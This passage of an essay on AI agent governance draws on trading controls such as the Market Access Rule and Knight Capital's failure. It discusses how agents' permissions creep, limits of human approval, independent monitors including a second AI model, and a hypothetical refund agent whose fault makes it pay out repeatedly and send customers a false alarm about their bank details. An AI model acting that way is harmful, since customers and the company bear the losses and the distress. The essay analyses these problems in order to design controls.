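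Chin's account of the timing is convincing, but "loss of control" describes what happened less well. Chin concedes that nobody lost autonomy or their life. Regulators and exchanges changed the trading halts within three years, so people could still rewrite the rules of a market they could no longer run by hand.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that once AI sets the pace, people need still more AI just to keep up. It predicts that people will gradually lose control through many small, sensible decisions, until switching the systems off would be too disruptive. Market making went roughly this way, and the NYSE could not now bring back the thousands of people who once worked on its floor. But block traders and long-term investors did not have to match the speed of the fastest firms. The halts of March 2020 also showed that markets could tolerate stopping the machines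 for a while, though replacing the programs permanently would be harder.

### Trading controls as a model for AI agents

*Useful Is Not Governable*, an essay by meelod, starts from Knight and argues that companies should treat an agent's ability to act as brokers are supposed to treat market access, as a privilege with limits. A company would decide what an agent may propose, what it may prepare, what it may do with approval and what it may never do. For example, an agent that suggests a correction to a program should not automatically be able to install it.

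The essay's main concern is that an AI system's permissions can grow gradually. One person connects it to a database, and another automates the last click because it is tedious. Knight's router became dangerous in much the same way, through a series of changes that each looked harmless.

It is also sceptical of human approval, which can come from an expert with time to think or a tired employee clicking through a queue. Citigroup's trader clicked past a list of 711 warnings without reading it. Breeden also considers it unrealistic to involve a person in everything an agent does.

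The FMSB's members expect practical limits on explaining how increasingly complex models reach decisions, so they favour monitoring the models' outputs and putting independent controls around them. The FMSB is an industry body, and its view that existing controls already deal well with many of the risks suits its members. But its reasoning is sound for trading, because a capital threshold could stop an AI agent as well as it could stop a faulty router.

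This approach may be hard to apply in other sectors. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute (which has no connection with Knight Capital), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that races to cut corners on safety differ from one sector to another, and that regulators do better where it is clear who caused the harm. Responsibility is unusually easy to trace in trading. Every order carries a broker's identification, and investigators traced Knight's losses to one server. But the Flash Crash shows that even in trading, responsibility quickly becomes unclear when several firms' programs interact.

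### Which features of trading carry over

Four features made the Market Access Rule workable. Orders reach an exchange only through licensed firms, and each order has a price and size that a program can check. Losses usually show up quickly, and the firm at fault often pays much of the cost. Agents that do other work have some of these features:

| Feature of trading | Agents that spend money | Agents that write code | Agents that send messages |
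|---|---|---|---|
| Access runs through licensed firms | Mostly, through banks and card issuers | No | No |
| A program can check each action against a limit | Yes, for the amount and the payee | Partly, by running tests | Only for things like number and recipient |
| Losses are quick and visible | Usually | Sometimes, but a fault can lie hidden for years | Often not |
| The firm at fault pays much of the cost | Depends on contracts and payment rules | Users may pay instead | Recipients may pay instead |

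Spending by AI agents is the closest parallel to trading. Robinhood launched a credit card for agents on the same day as its trading service for them. The agent gets its own virtual card, and the customer can set a monthly limit and require approval for each purchase. Like a broker checking orders, a card issuer is well placed to enforce these controls because the money has to pass through it.

No such gate exists for code or messages. An agent can send e-mail through many providers and install software on machines its owner rents or controls. The companies that run the leading models could act as a gate by refusing certain requests, but people can also download an open model and run it privately. Breeden puts these models only four to eight months behind the best closed ones and notes that people can get around their safeguards.

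A program can test some properties of code. Comparing Knight's eight servers would have found the one with the old software. Europe requires firms to test an algorithm away from the market, have a named person approve it and then use it on a small scale at first. The same steps would suit a coding agent well. But a fault that tests miss can stay hidden. Knight broke Power Peg's counter in 2005 and did not find out until 2012.

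### One agent and 212 customers

Take a company that asks its agent to refund $40 to each of 212 customers after a service failure and to send each an explanation. The total should be $8,480. Because of a fault, the agent does not record which refunds it has made, so it keeps making them. It also tells every customer, wrongly, that the failure exposed their bank details. The company has copied its checks from a broker:

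| Check | Refund | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company authorised this agent? | Yes | Yes |
| Does a rule forbid the action? | No | No |
| Is it too large? | No, $40 is normal | No, it is 90 words long |
| Is it a duplicate? | Yes, the customer already has a refund | The first one to each customer is not |
| Does it take the total over the limit? | Yes, after $10,000 | No, the company expected 212 messages |

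The refunds closely resemble Knight's child orders, and the same controls catch them. If the duplicate check failed, a $10,000 limit would stop the agent after 250 refunds, and the company would lose $1,520. Without either control, an agent making one refund a second would pay out $108,000 in 45 minutes.

The false message passes every check the first time the company sends it to each customer. The messages have the length and number the company wanted, and only their meaning is wrong. Sending them doesn't change the company's accounts, so the first sign of trouble may be a call from a frightened customer. The company can't take the messages back, and some of the harm falls on customers, who spend a morning closing accounts.

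If every customer gets the same text, a person could prevent this by reading the message once. If the agent writes a different one for each customer, reading all 212 at a minute apiece takes over three and a half hours. Reading ten at random would probably reveal a mistake repeated in all of them, but would find a single bad message less than 5% of the time. The company could have a second AI model read them all as an independent check, although that model may miss the same kinds of mistakes as the first, and it would be judging meaning rather than comparing two numbers.

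Some harms happen more slowly than this one. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. No running total could have triggered a warning at the time, because nobody knew how many patients the tool had missed.

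Agents also change after a company has approved them. meelod points out that a supplier may update the model, or a new tool may alter what the agent does. Latour had this problem without any AI, when its parent company's engineers changed code that the two firms shared. A yearly review like the one the Market Access Rule requires could miss many updates to a model. Shutting an agent down may also be harder, since its owner has to know which passwords it holds and which of its actions are still under way. Disconnecting an agent from a broker is easier, but the owner still holds the shares it bought.

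### Two ways to read the Market Access Rule

Rule 15c3-5 gives some grounds for optimism about AI. It bound every broker, so firms could keep racing without dropping their checks, and suppliers competed to make the checks faster.

A similar rule might work for AI agents that trade through brokers. If the SEC required every broker to offer a separate account for the agent, a limit on orders over a short period and a record of what the customer asked for, no broker would lose business by providing them. Robinhood already provides the separate account, and says its support team can compare a customer's request with what the agent did. Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* says regulators are unlikely to leave all the blame with the customer, and that "Know Your Agent" rules could add to brokers' costs.

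The case for pessimism is that Knight was already subject to the rule and still failed, and that other brokers were making basic mistakes with their limits more than a decade later. If firms with compliance departments, regular examinations and a great deal of their own money at stake could not apply the controls reliably, a small company with a new AI agent is unlikely to do better just because the law requires it.

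Both readings are partly right. The rule dealt with the pressure to abandon checks, but it did not make Knight examine its controls properly. A law on AI agents could likewise stop developers from weakening safety to compete with one another, yet leave many of them with limits that do not work in practice. The trading case suggests that the law should at least specify the control it requires, and that somebody should test the control by trying to exceed its limit. This test would take an afternoon for the refund agent, but it is not clear what the limit would be for the message.

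Atkins draws a more relaxed lesson from the same industry. In the late 1990s the SEC let electronic trading systems develop under temporary permissions, and only later wrote rules for them, Regulation ATS. He presents this as a model for regulating new technology. The approach worked well enough for venues that matched orders, but unfiltered access also had time to become common before the SEC moved to end it.

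Waiting may also leave firms unsure what the rules require. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Will AI Change Financial Services Regulation?* reports that FINRA first responded to e-mail by reminding brokers that the record-keeping rules applied to any technology. Regulators issued occasional notices through the late 1990s, but firms learned what the rules meant mainly from the examinations and enforcement cases that followed.

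### How fast institutions move

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI will be transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on those abilities. The NYSE supports their argument, because trading there stayed mostly manual until the SEC changed the rules.

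Arbitrage between Chicago and New York is a less comfortable precedent, because programs took it over before institutions had changed, and everyone else had to trade in the resulting market. AI agents at brokers look more like this case so far. When Finance Magnates reported on them, brokers had been connecting them for only about six months, while even the Market Access Rule took a year and a half from proposal until most of it applied.

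A company that is slow to change its systems can still run software that does damage quickly. Knight left its unused Power Peg code in place for nine years, and when the code was triggered by mistake, the router caused heavy losses in less than an hour. The speed at which companies adopt agents is therefore a poor guide to how much time they will have to respond when one goes wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also argues for resilience over measures such as restricting what AI companies may release, and discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for it. Price bands and capital thresholds provide this kind of resilience because they limit the damage when a trading program fails, without restricting which programs firms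 use. They were also fairly cheap, because exchanges and brokers already handled every order and could add the checks to equipment they owned. A government that wanted similar protection for agents that write code or send messages would first have to decide who should check what the agents do.
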